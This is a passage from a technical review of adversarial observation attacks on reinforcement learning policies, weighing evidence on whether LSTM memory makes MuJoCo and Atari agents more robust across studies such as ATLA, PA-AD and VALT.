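The Cartpole results give a rough idea of the noise. Russo and Proutiere again made two plots, one for the policy on which the attacker trained and one averaged over all policies. There was only one DRQN policy, so its results should be identical in both. But its mean loss under the gradient attack is 4.7 per cent in one plot and 3.8 per cent in the other, and under the learned attack it is 13.8 and 14.5 per cent. If these are repeated tests of the same policy, retesting alone shifts the mean loss by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, while DRQN's whole advantage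 over DQN is between 1.6 and 2.7 points. A second DRQN policy would also add variation between training runs.

It is also unclear how similar the DQN and DRQN networks were. Russo and Proutiere list the layer sizes of their DQN and DDPG networks but not of the DRQN ones. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, trained recurrent policies with many combinations of design choices. On one simulated walking task, training the network on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 raised the return from 121 to 264. On another such task, changing the training algorithm increased the return almost sevenfold. They measured return on partially observable tasks, not resistance to attack, but if such choices can change a recurrent policy's ordinary performance this much, one DRQN implementation can hardly be taken as representative of recurrent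 policies in general.

Adding an LSTM also changes more than the policy's memory. It changes the number of parameters and the difficulty of training, and perhaps how smoothly the policy responds to its input. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, propose a way to measure such side effects on ordinary returns. They train a policy with memory and one without on a task where the full state is visible, so that memory has nothing to infer, and subtract:

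memory bias = return with memory − return without memory

They found that this bias differs between types of memory, so a higher return does not by itself show that a network remembers better. The same applies to returns under attack. A useful control for DRQN would be an LSTM trained with its hidden state reset to zero before every observation. It would have the same layers and number of parameters but no memory. If it resisted attack as well as the ordinary DRQN policy, memory could not be the reason for that policy's robustness.

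### An attacker that treats memory as noise

Even if an attacker did train directly against DRQN, it was at a disadvantage because it observed only the true state and not the policy's hidden state.

The training method made this worse. After each step, the attacker stored the true state, the false state, the reward and the next true state, and it later learned from stored steps drawn in random order. With a memoryless victim, each stored step is a fair sample of what happens when the attacker presents that false state in that true state, but with a recurrent victim the outcome also depends on the victim's hidden state, which the attacker does not store. The resulting variation looks like randomness in the environment, so the attacker learns which false state works best on average over the hidden states it encountered.

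It is unknown how much ignoring the DRQN policy's hidden state weakened the attack. On tasks where the current observation reveals the full environment state, the policy may have relied so little on its hidden state that ignoring it made no difference, but then memory can't have done much to protect the policy either. If the policy did rely on its hidden state, the attack was probably too weak to measure its robustness. So the experiment can't easily give strong support to the claim that memory protects the policy.

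There is also direct evidence that the learned attack fell short of the optimum on MountainCar. Russo and Proutiere ran an extra experiment in which the victim's gradient guided the attacker's exploration during training, while the attacker still learned from whole episodes. The victim's average episode score was −103.4 without an attack and −134.6 under the gradient attack. The standard learned attacker lowered it to −163.2, and the one with guided exploration to −173.6. They caution that the improvement depends heavily on the choice of parameters. Because the standard attacker had not found the worst case, the losses in the table are lower bounds on what an attacker could do within the budget.

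### Continuous actions and the gradient attack

The gradient attack barely affected the DDPG policies, even though they had no memory. On LunarLander, their average return even rose slightly. Russo and Proutiere attribute this to the smoothness of DDPG policies.

The policies were less robust than the gradient attack implied, since the learned attack reduced their return by 10.4 and 17.9 per cent within the same budget. The difference could come from misleading gradients, or just from the learned attacker's ability to plan ahead. On LunarLander, only budgets of at least 0.1 caused a major loss, and Russo and Proutiere suggest that this is because they had not rescaled all the state variables to a common range.

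Comparing DDPG with DQN also means comparing different tasks. The discrete car loses a point for every step, so its score measures delay directly. The continuous car gains most of its score by reaching the top and loses some for the force it uses. A 10 per cent loss in one task and a 50 per cent loss in the other therefore don't show that the first policy is five times as robust.

A more recent benchmark, *RoAd-RL* (2026), suggests that gradient attacks can hurt continuous control. It tests policies on LunarLander with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and keeps the total perturbation within the budget. Policies trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, were particularly vulnerable to PGD. *RoAd-RL* explains this with almost the reverse of the argument from smoothness: a smooth policy has informative gradients,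 so an attack that follows them for several steps can find a damaging direction. The two arguments are compatible, because smoothness limits the harm from a perturbation of a given size but also makes the most harmful perturbation easier to find. The single step that Russo and Proutiere used may have been too crude to find it.

The order of the two attacks was reversed for DQN, which scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, where 1 means no loss. *RoAd-RL* attributes this to one large step easily carrying an observation across the boundary between two actions. That is plausible, but Athalye and colleagues also list a one-step attack beating an iterative one as a warning sign of masked gradients. A policy can also appear robust because it performs badly even without an attack. The benchmark's PPO policy played LunarLander so poorly that small perturbations sometimes improved its score.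 Russo and Proutiere avoided this problem by requiring every victim to play nearly as well as the reference.

### Later evidence on memory

Settling the matter would require training recurrent, transformer and memoryless policies the same way, without an attacker, and then attacking each equally strongly. Few later experiments do this, but newer work has examined parts of the problem, and much of it shows how memory can make a policy less robust.

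Wang and colleagues studied seven kinds of memory, including the GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), several newer recurrent designs and a transformer, which looks back at earlier observations directly instead of summarising them in a hidden state. They built small video games in pairs, one version showing the full state and the other hiding part of it. To see which observations a policy relied on, they computed the gradient of its final Q-values with respect to every earlier observation o(t), and then each observation's share of the total:

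share(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(a)/∂o(t)‖ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂Q(a)/∂o(i)‖

Wang and colleagues found that observations from the whole episode influenced policies in fully visible versions of games, where the latest observation contains everything the policy needs and earlier ones should have almost no influence. This held for every type of memory and every game they tested. They then showed that unfamiliar situations could contaminate a policy's memory and disturb its actions long afterwards.

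Wang and colleagues' results make it more likely that Russo and Proutiere's DRQN policies, which also trained on fully visible tasks, used old observations even though they didn't need to. Using old observations could dilute the effect of a false one, but it also allows a false observation to affect later actions. Wang and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs rather than perturbations chosen by an attacker, so their results show that this effect on later actions is possible but don't measure how much an attacker could gain from it.

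*ARB4WM*, the benchmark of planning agents, does use attackers, and the agents they attack keep a recurrent hidden state. Attacking the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacking the second half, although both attacks covered the same number of frames. *ARB4WM* attributes this to early attacks corrupting the hidden state before the agent has a reliable estimate of its situation. This explanation is incomplete, because an early attack would also do more damage to many memoryless policies. A robot that falls over at the start of an episode loses all the reward it could have earned later, whether or not its policy has memory.

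The results for intermittent attacks are more informative about memory. When the attacker altered every other frame, performance still dropped substantially, so one unaltered frame was not enough for the hidden state to recover. With more unaltered frames in between, the agents partly recovered. This is roughly what dilution predicts. Russo and Proutiere's attackers could alter the observation at every step, which is when dilution should help least.

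Another comparison, in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021), suggests that a general method for partial observability isn't always the best defence. It tested several agents with the same number of parameters, corrupting their observations at random with FGSM, noise or blank inputs. A POMDP method that learns to infer the hidden state from past observations failed to reach the target score in most of the experiments. The most successful agent learned to recognise corrupted observations from labels supplied during training, and switched between two sets of layers accordingly.

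Unlike Russo and Proutiere's agents, these agents were trained with the interference present, for at most 400 episodes. The POMDP method may therefore have failed because it learns slowly, as the researchers suggest. Still, the result fits the earlier worked example, where memory didn't help an agent that treated every report as accurate.

### Robustness to changed dynamics

There is better evidence that recurrent policies cope well with changes in the environment itself. Ni and colleagues tested them on three simulated robots whose density and friction varied between episodes. The policies could not observe these properties but could infer them from how the robot responded to their actions. The table gives the average return over 100 variants of each robot and the average over the worst 10.

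| Robot | All variants | Worst 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 2,278 | 1,587 |
| Hopper | 2,392 | 1,169 |
| Walker | 1,807 | 766 |

On all three robots, the recurrent policies did at least as well as MRPO, a specialised method for robust reinforcement learning. MRPO optimises the worst case directly and has access to the hidden properties, whereas the recurrent policies were trained only to maximise average return. On Cheetah, the recurrent policy also beat a memoryless policy that was given the density and friction. Ni and colleagues attribute this unexpected result to poor tuning of the memoryless policy, and expect that a well-tuned one would do better than the recurrent policy.

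Memory helps here for reasons that mostly disappear under an observation attack. The robot's sensor readings are uncorrupted, so every step adds reliable evidence about its friction. The friction stays the same throughout an episode, so earlier evidence remains valid. The policy also trains on many variants before the test and learns which observations are informative. An observation attacker corrupts the evidence the policy would use to adapt, can change the corruption at each step, and in these experiments appears only after training.

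The worst 10 of 100 variants are not an adversarial worst case either, because nobody chose the friction after studying the policy or changed it mid-episode in response to the policy's hidden state. Learning to identify friction does not by itself teach a recurrent policy to detect falsified observations. Ni and colleagues similarly distinguish their work from earlier reports that memory makes policies more robust to attack. They point out that Russo and Proutiere, and Zhang and colleagues in their 2021 comparison of PPO with and without an LSTM, trained recurrent policies in a single MDP without adversaries, whereas Ni and colleagues trained theirs on a distribution of MDPs.

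## Control experiments on policies trained against a learned attacker

A policy trained without an attacker learns to treat its observations as true, so its memory does little to help it detect false ones. To learn otherwise, it has to train on falsified observations. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots this way, using alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), in which a policy and an attacker learn in turn. Their policies with an LSTM outperformed those without one. How much of that lead is due to memory is less certain, and stronger attacks have since lowered the scores considerably.

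### Training policy and attacker in turn

ATLA begins with two untrained networks, one for the policy and one for the attacker. Each round has four steps:

1. With the attacker fixed, the policy acts for a batch of time steps and receives a perturbed observation at each one.
2. PPO updates the policy to increase its return.
3. With the policy fixed, the attacker perturbs the observations in another batch.
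4. PPO updates the attacker, whose reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed.

The attacker receives the true state and outputs a change to each number in it. A final step reduces any change larger than ε to ε. The policy learns only from the altered observations. It performed worse when Zhang and colleagues used the true states in its updates instead.

The policy faces a POMDP while the attacker is fixed, but the attacker stays fixed for only one batch at a time. Each side makes a single update before the other moves, so neither finds its best reply, and training is not guaranteed to settle at an equilibrium. The policy could learn to correct for one kind of false observation and lose that ability once the attacker switches to another. Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably, but robustness did not rise steadily. On one task, the policy's return under a strong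 attack rose from 1,089 to 3,181 between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through training, then fell to 2,244 by the end.

They also combined ATLA with a defence from their 2020 paper, SA-PPO, which adds a smoothness penalty to PPO's training objective:

penalty = κ · max over s̄ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | s̄))

Here D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the true state and a permitted false one, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages any large change in behaviour, even one that wouldn't reduce the policy's reward. ATLA, by contrast, lets the network respond sharply to small changes in its input, as long as the attacker can't use them to reduce the reward.

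SA-PPO computes a bound on the largest change in a policy's action distribution that an allowed perturbation of its observation can cause. This bound takes a lot of computation for an LSTM, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the largest change with two noisy gradient steps instead. Training can lower this estimate by making the policy smoother, or by making the gradient steps miss the largest change.

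### Hundreds of attackers for each policy

The four tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and reward a robot mainly for moving forward. The robot has one leg in Hopper, two in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and four in Ant. Each observation has 11 numbers in Hopper, 17 in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 in Ant. The budget, in the maximum norm, was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

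Zhang and colleagues used six types of attack:

- Random noise within the budget.
- A critic attack, which follows the gradient of the victim's own value network.
- Maximal action difference (MAD), which uses gradients to change the current action as much as possible.
- Robust Sarsa, which learns a separate Q-function for the victim and follows its gradient towards actions of low value.
- Snooping, which trains an imitation of the victim, computes a MAD perturbation on the imitation and shows it to the victim.
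- A learned attacker.

They learned 30 Q-functions for the Robust Sarsa attack and trained 100 to 200 learned attackers per victim, then counted only the most damaging attack of each type.

For every method and task, they trained 21 policies, ranked them by their lowest return under the first four attacks, and kept the median one. They then tested only this policy against the learned attackers. The table gives the lowest mean return under any of the six attacks, with the standard deviation over 50 episodes.

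| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no memory | 636 ± 9 | 1,086 ± 516 | −872 ± 436 | −660 ± 218 |
| PPO, LSTM | 784 ± 48 | 1,259 ± 937 | −513 ± 104 | −886 ± 30 |
| SA-PPO, no memory | 1,076 ± 791 | 2,908 ± 1,136 | 2,511 ± 1,117 | 3,028 ± 23 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 ± 40 | 2,213 ± 915 | 33 ± 327 | 2,170 ± 2,097 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 1,224 ± 191 | 3,219 ± 1,132 | 716 ± 256 | 2,485 ± 1,488 |
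| ATLA, LSTM and smoothness penalty | 1,772 ± 802 | 3,239 ± 894 | 3,765 ± 101 | 4,806 ± 603 |

An LSTM trained without an attacker gives little or no protection. The LSTM policies did slightly better than the memoryless ones on three tasks and worse on HalfCheetah. They lost more than half of their ordinary return on all four tasks. A negative return means the robot ran backwards.

The strength of the attacker in training also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained memoryless policies against the 2018 gradient attack by Pattanaik and colleagues. On Hopper, their lowest return was 291, less than half that of a policy with no defence.

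### How much of ATLA's gain is due to memory

With ATLA, the LSTM policy had a higher mean return than the memoryless one on every task. The spreads overlap on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but they measure how much each policy's return varied between episodes, not how uncertain its mean is. With 50 episodes, the standard error of a mean is about a seventh of the spread. On Walker2d, the gap between the two policies is 1,006 with a standard error of about 206, so these two policies almost certainly differ. The gaps on Hopper and Ant are even clearer. On HalfCheetah, the gap is 315 with a standard error of about 364, so it is no evidence of a difference.

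These errors don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Choosing the median of 21 policies protects against a lucky run, but the ranking didn't include the learned attacker, which was the strongest. A policy that was average under the first four attacks may not have been average under that one. If memory made no difference, the LSTM would still win on all four tasks about one time in sixteen.

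The result on HalfCheetah also depends on the attack. The memoryless policy had its lowest return, 2,170, under Robust Sarsa. Under the learned attacker alone, it scored 2,709, compared with 2,485 for the LSTM policy.

The LSTM policies trained with ATLA also earned more than the memoryless ones when nobody attacked them. As a share of that ordinary return, the two types of policy kept:

| Task | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM |
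|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 38% | 35% |
| Walker2d | 71% | 82% |
| Ant | 1% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 40% | 43% |

On Hopper, then, the whole lead comes from a better policy overall, not from a smaller proportional loss. Memory could still be the cause. A memoryless policy must react to a given reading the same way whether or not the attacker has falsified it, while a recurrent policy may be able to infer from recent readings that no attack is under way and act less cautiously.

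The results support the claim that recurrent policies gain more from training against an attacker, most clearly on Walker2d and Ant, but the reason could be size rather than memory. Based on the layer sizes that Zhang and colleagues list, the LSTM policy for Hopper has about 34,000 parameters and the memoryless one about 5,100. Showing that memory is the reason would require a control that the DRQN tests also lacked, an LSTM whose hidden state resets at every step.

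A weak attacker could also have favoured the LSTM policies. The learned attacker apparently did not receive the victim's hidden state, but it could use its own LSTM to infer it. During training, the attacker sampled its perturbations at random, but its network was not given the sampled values, so it knew only roughly what the victim had observed.

The results suggest that this attacker missed the worst case. The six types of attack covered 28 combinations of training method and task. In five of those combinations, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the best learned attacker, and in four of the five the victim had an LSTM. An optimal attacker would always do at least as much damage as Robust Sarsa, so the scores of the recurrent policies are probably more inflated than those of the memoryless ones.

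### The LSTM's advantage depends on the attack

For policies trained without an attacker, the results under each attack are more informative than the lowest result across attacks, because the attacks work differently. MAD is based only on the current action, Robust Sarsa uses a learned estimate of later rewards, and the learned attacker is trained on whole episodes.

| Task | Policy | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
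|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No memory | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | LSTM | 3,060 | 2,397 | 811 | 784 |
| Walker2d | No memory | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | LSTM | 2,785 | 2,471 | 1,259 | 1,523 |
| Ant | No memory | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | LSTM | 5,696 | 3,800 | 1,069 | −513 |
| HalfCheetah | No memory | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | LSTM | 5,609 | 4,768 | 2,899 | −886 |

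On HalfCheetah, the LSTM policy kept 85 per cent of its return under MAD and the memoryless policy kept 26 per cent, but the LSTM policy did worse than the memoryless one under the learned attacker. Testing with MAD alone would have made the LSTM policy look highly robust. The LSTM's advantage also shrank sharply on Hopper and Ant as the attacks improved. A recurrent policy trained without an attacker can therefore be much more robust than a memoryless one to one-step gradient attacks but hardly any more robust to stronger attacks.

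DRQN policies, by contrast, had appeared more robust than DQN policies even under a learned attacker. The most likely reason for the difference is that the attacker in that experiment was weaker, since it had no memory and may never have trained against the recurrent policy.

The perturbation budgets also differ. Changing all 17 of HalfCheetah's observation values by 0.15 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.62, whereas the main DRQN tests used a length of 0.05. The two sets of tasks may not use comparable units, but memory could plausibly protect somewhat against small perturbations but not large ones.

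### What the smoothness penalty added

Adding an LSTM to ATLA raised the lowest return by 248 on Hopper, 1,006 on Walker2d, 683 on Ant and 315 on HalfCheetah. Adding the penalty to the LSTM version raised it by a further 548 on Hopper, 20 on Walker2d, 3,049 on Ant and 2,321 on HalfCheetah. The penalty added more than the LSTM on every task except Walker2d. On Ant, even the memoryless SA-PPO policy did far better than ATLA with an LSTM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Ant's many inputs, which make the network itself the main weakness.

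Smoothing a policy lowers its ordinary return, because a policy that reacts less to false readings also reacts less to real ones. SA-PPO reduced HalfCheetah's ordinary return from 7,117 to 3,632. On Hopper, the heaviest penalty reduced ordinary return to 1,436, and no setting of κ matched ATLA's robustness.

The experiments omit one useful combination, ATLA with the penalty but without an LSTM. Without this comparison, the performance of the best method in the table can't be attributed to memory, because a feedforward network trained with the same penalty and attacker might have done nearly as well.

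### A stronger attack on the same policies

An attacker that must choose 111 changes at every step, as on Ant, has a hard learning problem. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made it easier with PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which splits the attacker in two. The director learns by reinforcement which action to push the victim toward. The actor then uses gradients through the victim's network to search within the budget for the false observation that brings the victim closest to that action. On Ant, the director has to choose only 8 numbers.

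Like the attack that stores the victim's actions instead of false images, PA-AD works because a false observation affects a memoryless victim only through the action it causes. For such victims, Sun and colleagues proved that the director's best strategy yields the strongest possible attack, provided that the actor solves its search problem exactly. The proof doesn't cover an LSTM victim. The actor needs the victim's current hidden state to compute the victim's action, but the director, in their definition, sees only the true state. PA-AD can therefore accurately steer a recurrent policy's current action, but it can't take the policy's memory into account when planning.

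"Who Is the Strongest Enemy?" tests PA-AD on the best policies from 2021, with the same budgets. The last column shows policies trained with PA-ATLA, the paper's version of alternating training with PA-AD as the attacker, and gives their lowest return under any attack tested.

| Task | ATLA with LSTM and penalty, lowest return in 2021 | The same under PA-AD | SA-PPO under PA-AD | PA-ATLA, lowest return |
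|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 ± 802 | 1,232 ± 350 | 856 ± 21 | 1,529 ± 284 |
| Walker2d | 3,239 ± 894 | 1,224 ± 770 | 1,042 ± 153 | 2,248 ± 131 |
| Ant | 3,765 ± 101 | 220 ± 338 | −1,296 ± 923 | 2,986 ± 864 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,806 ± 603 | 2,576 ± 1,548 | 2,512 ± 16 | 3,840 ± 673 |

The 2021 scores are out of date because PA-AD is a stronger attack. The best Ant policy had scored at least 3,765 against hundreds of attackers, and PA-AD removed almost all of that score. On HalfCheetah, the LSTM policy's lead over the memoryless SA-PPO policy shrank from 1,778 to 64 under PA-AD. On Ant, however, the lead grew slightly, so the stronger attack did not simply cancel whatever the LSTM and training against an attacker had contributed.

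PA-ATLA did better than ATLA on all four tasks, as expected from training against a stronger attacker. On Hopper, PA-ATLA's lowest return came from the older learned attacker, not from PA-AD, so training against the strongest known attack doesn't guarantee robustness to weaker ones. It isn't clear whether the PA-ATLA policies had an LSTM, so their scores aren't evidence for or against memory.

### Perturbations linked across time

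The learned attacker and PA-AD may both choose a completely new perturbation at every step. Real sensor errors often drift instead. One can model drift by adding a second limit to the usual budget. If p(t) is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

‖p(t)‖ ≤ ε and ‖p(t) − p(t−1)‖ ≤ δ

With δ = 0.1ε, a single reading takes 20 steps to swing from −ε to +ε.

The second limit can't make the worst case worse, since every attack it allows was already within the original budget. But it may help an attacker that is still learning. Take the running average from the analysis of gradients, h(t) = 0.8 h(t−1) + 0.2 x(t). If the attacker explores with independent random perturbations of standard deviation σ, they largely cancel, and h varies with a standard deviation of only

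σ · √(0.2² / (1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.33σ

A constant random offset moves h by its full size, about three times as far. An attacker that explores with slowly changing perturbations should therefore learn sooner that a constant perturbation defeats a policy with memory, while one that draws each step's perturbation independently may fail to find any that works.

Linked perturbations are more predictable for the victim. Suppose a sensor reads the robot's position. The difference between two successive readings can be wrong by up to 2ε under the ordinary budget, but by at most δ under the second limit. A policy that stores the previous reading can then estimate the robot's speed quite accurately, even if it can't determine the robot's exact position.

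The attacker also needs memory, because its last perturbation determines which ones it may choose next. Two false observations that cause the same action can leave the attacker with different options afterwards, so choosing the most harmful action is no longer enough, even against a memoryless victim. Neither ATLA nor PA-AD was built for this case, and their scores don't show whether the attacker's advantage or the victim's is larger.

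### Off-policy training in 2025

ATLA is slow because the attacker needs its own batches of experience. In 2025, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* introduced virtual alternative training (VALT), which doesn't need them. VALT builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored runs. If the agent learns its Q-function on the assumption that attacks will continue, that function already shows which false observations are worst, so no attacker has to learn by trial and error in the environment.

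One version, VALT-EPS, takes two gradient steps on the Q-function to look for the worst false observation and mixes the result with random noise. The other, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce false observations with probabilities

χ(s̄ | s) ∝ exp(−V(s, s̄) / α)

among those the budget permits. V(s, s̄) is the agent's expected return after it receives s̄ in state s, plus SAC's bonus for varied actions. With α = 4, the value for Ant, a report that costs the agent 4 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The researchers suspect that this softer opponent makes training more stable, because an exact equilibrium is hard to reach when both sides keep changing. VALT needed between 0.5 and 3 million steps per task, compared with 10 to 20 million for ATLA.

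The following scores are the lowest mean returns under eight attacks, including four kinds of learned attacker. Each comes from the median of eight training runs, tested for 20 episodes. Robust-PPO and Robust-SAC train with the smoothness penalty but without an attacker, and WocaR-PPO trains an extra Q-function for the worst case.

| Method | Memory | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
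| Robust-PPO | LSTM | 1,528 ± 353 | 281 ± 898 | 3,196 ± 83 | 2,839 ± 1,492 |
| ATLA-PPO | LSTM | 1,806 ± 665 | 2,359 ± 1,721 | 2,408 ± 98 | 3,504 ± 720 |
| WocaR-PPO | None | 1,575 ± 410 | 3,791 ± 1,045 | −637 ± 195 | 1,566 ± 1,081 |
| SAC | None | 2,979 ± 1 | 337 ± 567 | −1,953 ± 1,213 | −51 ± 267 |
| Robust-SAC | None | 2,947 ± 6 | 5,180 ± 808 | 68 ± 1,016 | 2,026 ± 417 |
| VALT-EPS | None | 3,212 ± 4 | 3,442 ± 2,428 | 1,487 ± 1,176 | 4,647 ± 180 |
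| VALT-SOFT | None | 2,986 ± 3 | 4,981 ± 1,567 | 2,757 ± 1,297 | 3,584 ± 61 |

Memoryless policies have the best score on every task except Ant, so high robustness on these benchmarks doesn't require memory. On Hopper, undefended SAC did better than every PPO method in the comparison, with or without an LSTM. The comparison includes no SAC policy trained with an LSTM, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from adding memory to SAC. VALT would need changes to use an LSTM, because its shortcut accounts only for a false observation's effect on the current action.

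The best evidence here that memory improves robustness comes from Robust-PPO. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* says the LSTM is the likely reason Robust-PPO did better than earlier work had reported. Under PA-AD attackers trained with PPO, it scored 2,188 on Hopper, 3,967 on Walker2d, 3,273 on Ant and 3,734 on HalfCheetah. The memoryless SA-PPO policies that Sun and colleagues attacked with the same method scored 856, 1,042, −1,296 and 2,512 respectively. But different teams trained the two sets of policies and tuned the penalty separately.

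Such differences between teams can be large. Sun and colleagues had used PA-AD to reduce the return of their ATLA policy on Ant to 220. PA-AD also produced the lowest return for ATLA on Ant in the 2025 tests, but that return was 2,408.

The Walker2d results are a reason to be cautious about all of these scores. Robust-PPO still scored about 4,000 against the strongest PPO-trained attacker from about seventy training runs. Attackers trained with SAC, from only four runs of each kind, reduced the same policy's score to less than 300. The SAC attackers apparently used ordinary feedforward networks, so an attacker did not need memory to defeat this LSTM policy. On Hopper, the PPO attackers did more damage than the SAC attackers.

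An attack that follows the gradient of the policy's own Q-function lowered VALT-SOFT's score on Ant more than any learned attacker did. SAC's Q-function estimates the return over many future steps, so an attack that lowers it is less short-sighted than one that only changes the current action. The smoothness penalty also still mattered, since VALT-EPS kept a score of only 2,416 on HalfCheetah without it.

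### Attacks that leave the task solvable

All these methods train with a fixed budget or raise it on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the robot is doing. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed budget is too strong in some states and too weak in others. A policy crossing a narrow bridge may need accurate readings to have any chance of success, while on open ground it could recover from much larger errors. If the attack makes the bridge impossible to cross, the policy receives no reward to learn from.

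Their attacker must leave a share α of the achievable return intact. Let Q* be the best return from a state and action without an attack, and Q° the best return under the strongest attack. An attack is permitted if a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

Q° + α (Q* − Q°)

If Q* is 100, Q° is 20 and α is 0.6, at least 68 must remain achievable. (This α has nothing to do with the one in VALT.)

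Nobody can compute these best returns for a large task, so the method trains networks to predict the return of a slowly updated copy of the policy under perturbations of different sizes. At each step, it tries 40 sizes and finds the largest one that preserves enough return. It then draws the perturbation size at random, usually below that limit but occasionally above it.

Schott and colleagues experimented only on HalfCheetah. They took a trained SAC policy and trained it for another 30 million steps against a gradient attack with a Euclidean budget. Policies trained against one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly to that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, and the new method with α = 0.6 did better still, both without an attack and at every perturbation size tested.

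The improvement is an average over three training runs, and the main tests used the same gradient attack as the training. Since gradient attacks had missed most of the damage that learned attackers could do to HalfCheetah's LSTM policies, a test with a learned attacker would be more convincing. The perturbations may also have been milder than in the earlier experiments. Their nominal maximum Euclidean length was 0.3, about half that of a change of 0.15 to all 17 numbers, if the units are the same.

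Schott and colleagues formulate their method for memoryless policies. Memory can affect whether a task stays solvable under attack, because a policy may be able to infer from a series of false readings what it cannot infer from the latest one alone. A recurrent policy could therefore, in principle, still receive useful reward when trained against stronger attacks than a memoryless policy could handle, but they did not test one.

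## Atari experiments with image observations

The simulated robots observe at most 111 numbers, whereas an Atari frame, shrunk and converted to greyscale, has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. More inputs give an attacker more ways to do harm. But most small changes to the pixels produce a picture that the game could never display, and a defender can exploit that. Between 2017 and 2025, attacks progressed from faint patterns that match no real screen to false frames that look like ordinary play. Researchers used memory mainly in defences that reconstruct the true state, and rarely tested recurrent policies.

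### Four games and three norms

In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies and attacked up to three of the best. Each result is an average over ten episodes.

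In many cases, FGSM with ε = 0.001 in the maximum norm cut the return by half or more. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this perturbation is at most about a quarter of one grey level on a 256-level scale, and saving the altered frame as an ordinary image would round it away. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but to exploit it an attacker would have to change the numbers inside the computer rather than the picture on the screen.

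At the same ε, the ℓ₁ attack usually reduced performance the most. At ε = 0.001, its budget over all 28,224 inputs is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack added a second ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

Perturbations computed on one policy also worked on others, but they lost some of their effect on policies trained with the same algorithm and more on policies trained with a different one. The exception was ℓ₁ perturbations, which transferred almost without loss for most games and algorithms. A plausible reason is that any competent Pong policy follows the ball, so a false ball misleads all of them, while a faint pattern exploits the details of one network.

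### Four frames are already a short memory

All of these policies were feedforward networks that received the usual stack of four frames, which acts as a fixed-length memory. A false frame influences four decisions and then leaves the stack. An LSTM, however, may keep a trace of the frame for the rest of the episode.

Attacks differ in how many of the stacked frames they may alter. Huang and colleagues perturbed all four frames before every decision. Each frame appears in four successive stacks, so their attacker could perturb the same frame in four different ways, in effect changing what the policy had already seen. Someone tampering with a camera couldn't do that. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) therefore let their attacker change only the newest frame.

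Under this restriction, the attacker can change only the newest of the four frames at each decision, which is a quarter of the inputs. If the gradients are about equally large in all four frames, FGSM's predicted immediate effect is also a quarter as large. The three older frames still carry perturbations, but the attacker computed those for earlier decisions. To plan well, the attacker has to track the last three perturbed frames as well as the true state. With a recurrent victim, the attacker has to track the victim's memory as well as the true state, and that memory is much harder to represent explicitly.

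Comparisons between stacked and recurrent policies also depend on which frames the attacker may alter. A recurrent policy usually receives one frame at a time. If the attacker may alter all four frames of a stack, it can change four times as many inputs when attacking the stacked policy, and the recurrent policy could look more robust for that reason alone. A fair test would allow changes only to the newest frame in both cases.

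### Moving one object by one pixel

Russo and Proutiere attacked a DQN policy for Pong with a far smaller set of changes. A filter finds the outlines of the ball and the two paddles, and four numbers describe the screen: the vertical position of each paddle and the two coordinates of the ball. Before each decision, the attacker moves one object by one pixel along one of these coordinates, so it has only eight changes to choose from. It uses DQN to learn which one to make.

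The victim had the maximum score when the attacker began training. After about 500 episodes, its score had fallen close to −20, where the worst possible is −21. The score fell this far even sooner when Russo and Proutiere tuned the attacker's training.

They give the size of the change as ε = 0.013 but again don't state the norm, so the figure means little. In the maximum norm it would be much larger, because a pixel at the edge of a moved paddle changes from the background's grey level to the paddle's. Unlike the 2017 attack, which alters every pixel in four frames, theirs alters a handful of pixels in one frame and is not removed by rounding to whole grey levels.

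Each false frame looks like a normal moment in a game of Pong, so the attack is hard to detect from a single frame. Memory might help, because the ball travels in straight lines between bounces. A policy could estimate its path fairly well from several positions, each wrong by at most one pixel. Russo and Proutiere list DRQN among the training methods for their discrete tasks, including Pong, but they report no attack on a recurrent Pong policy, so their experiment doesn't show whether memory helps.

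### Random noise as a baseline

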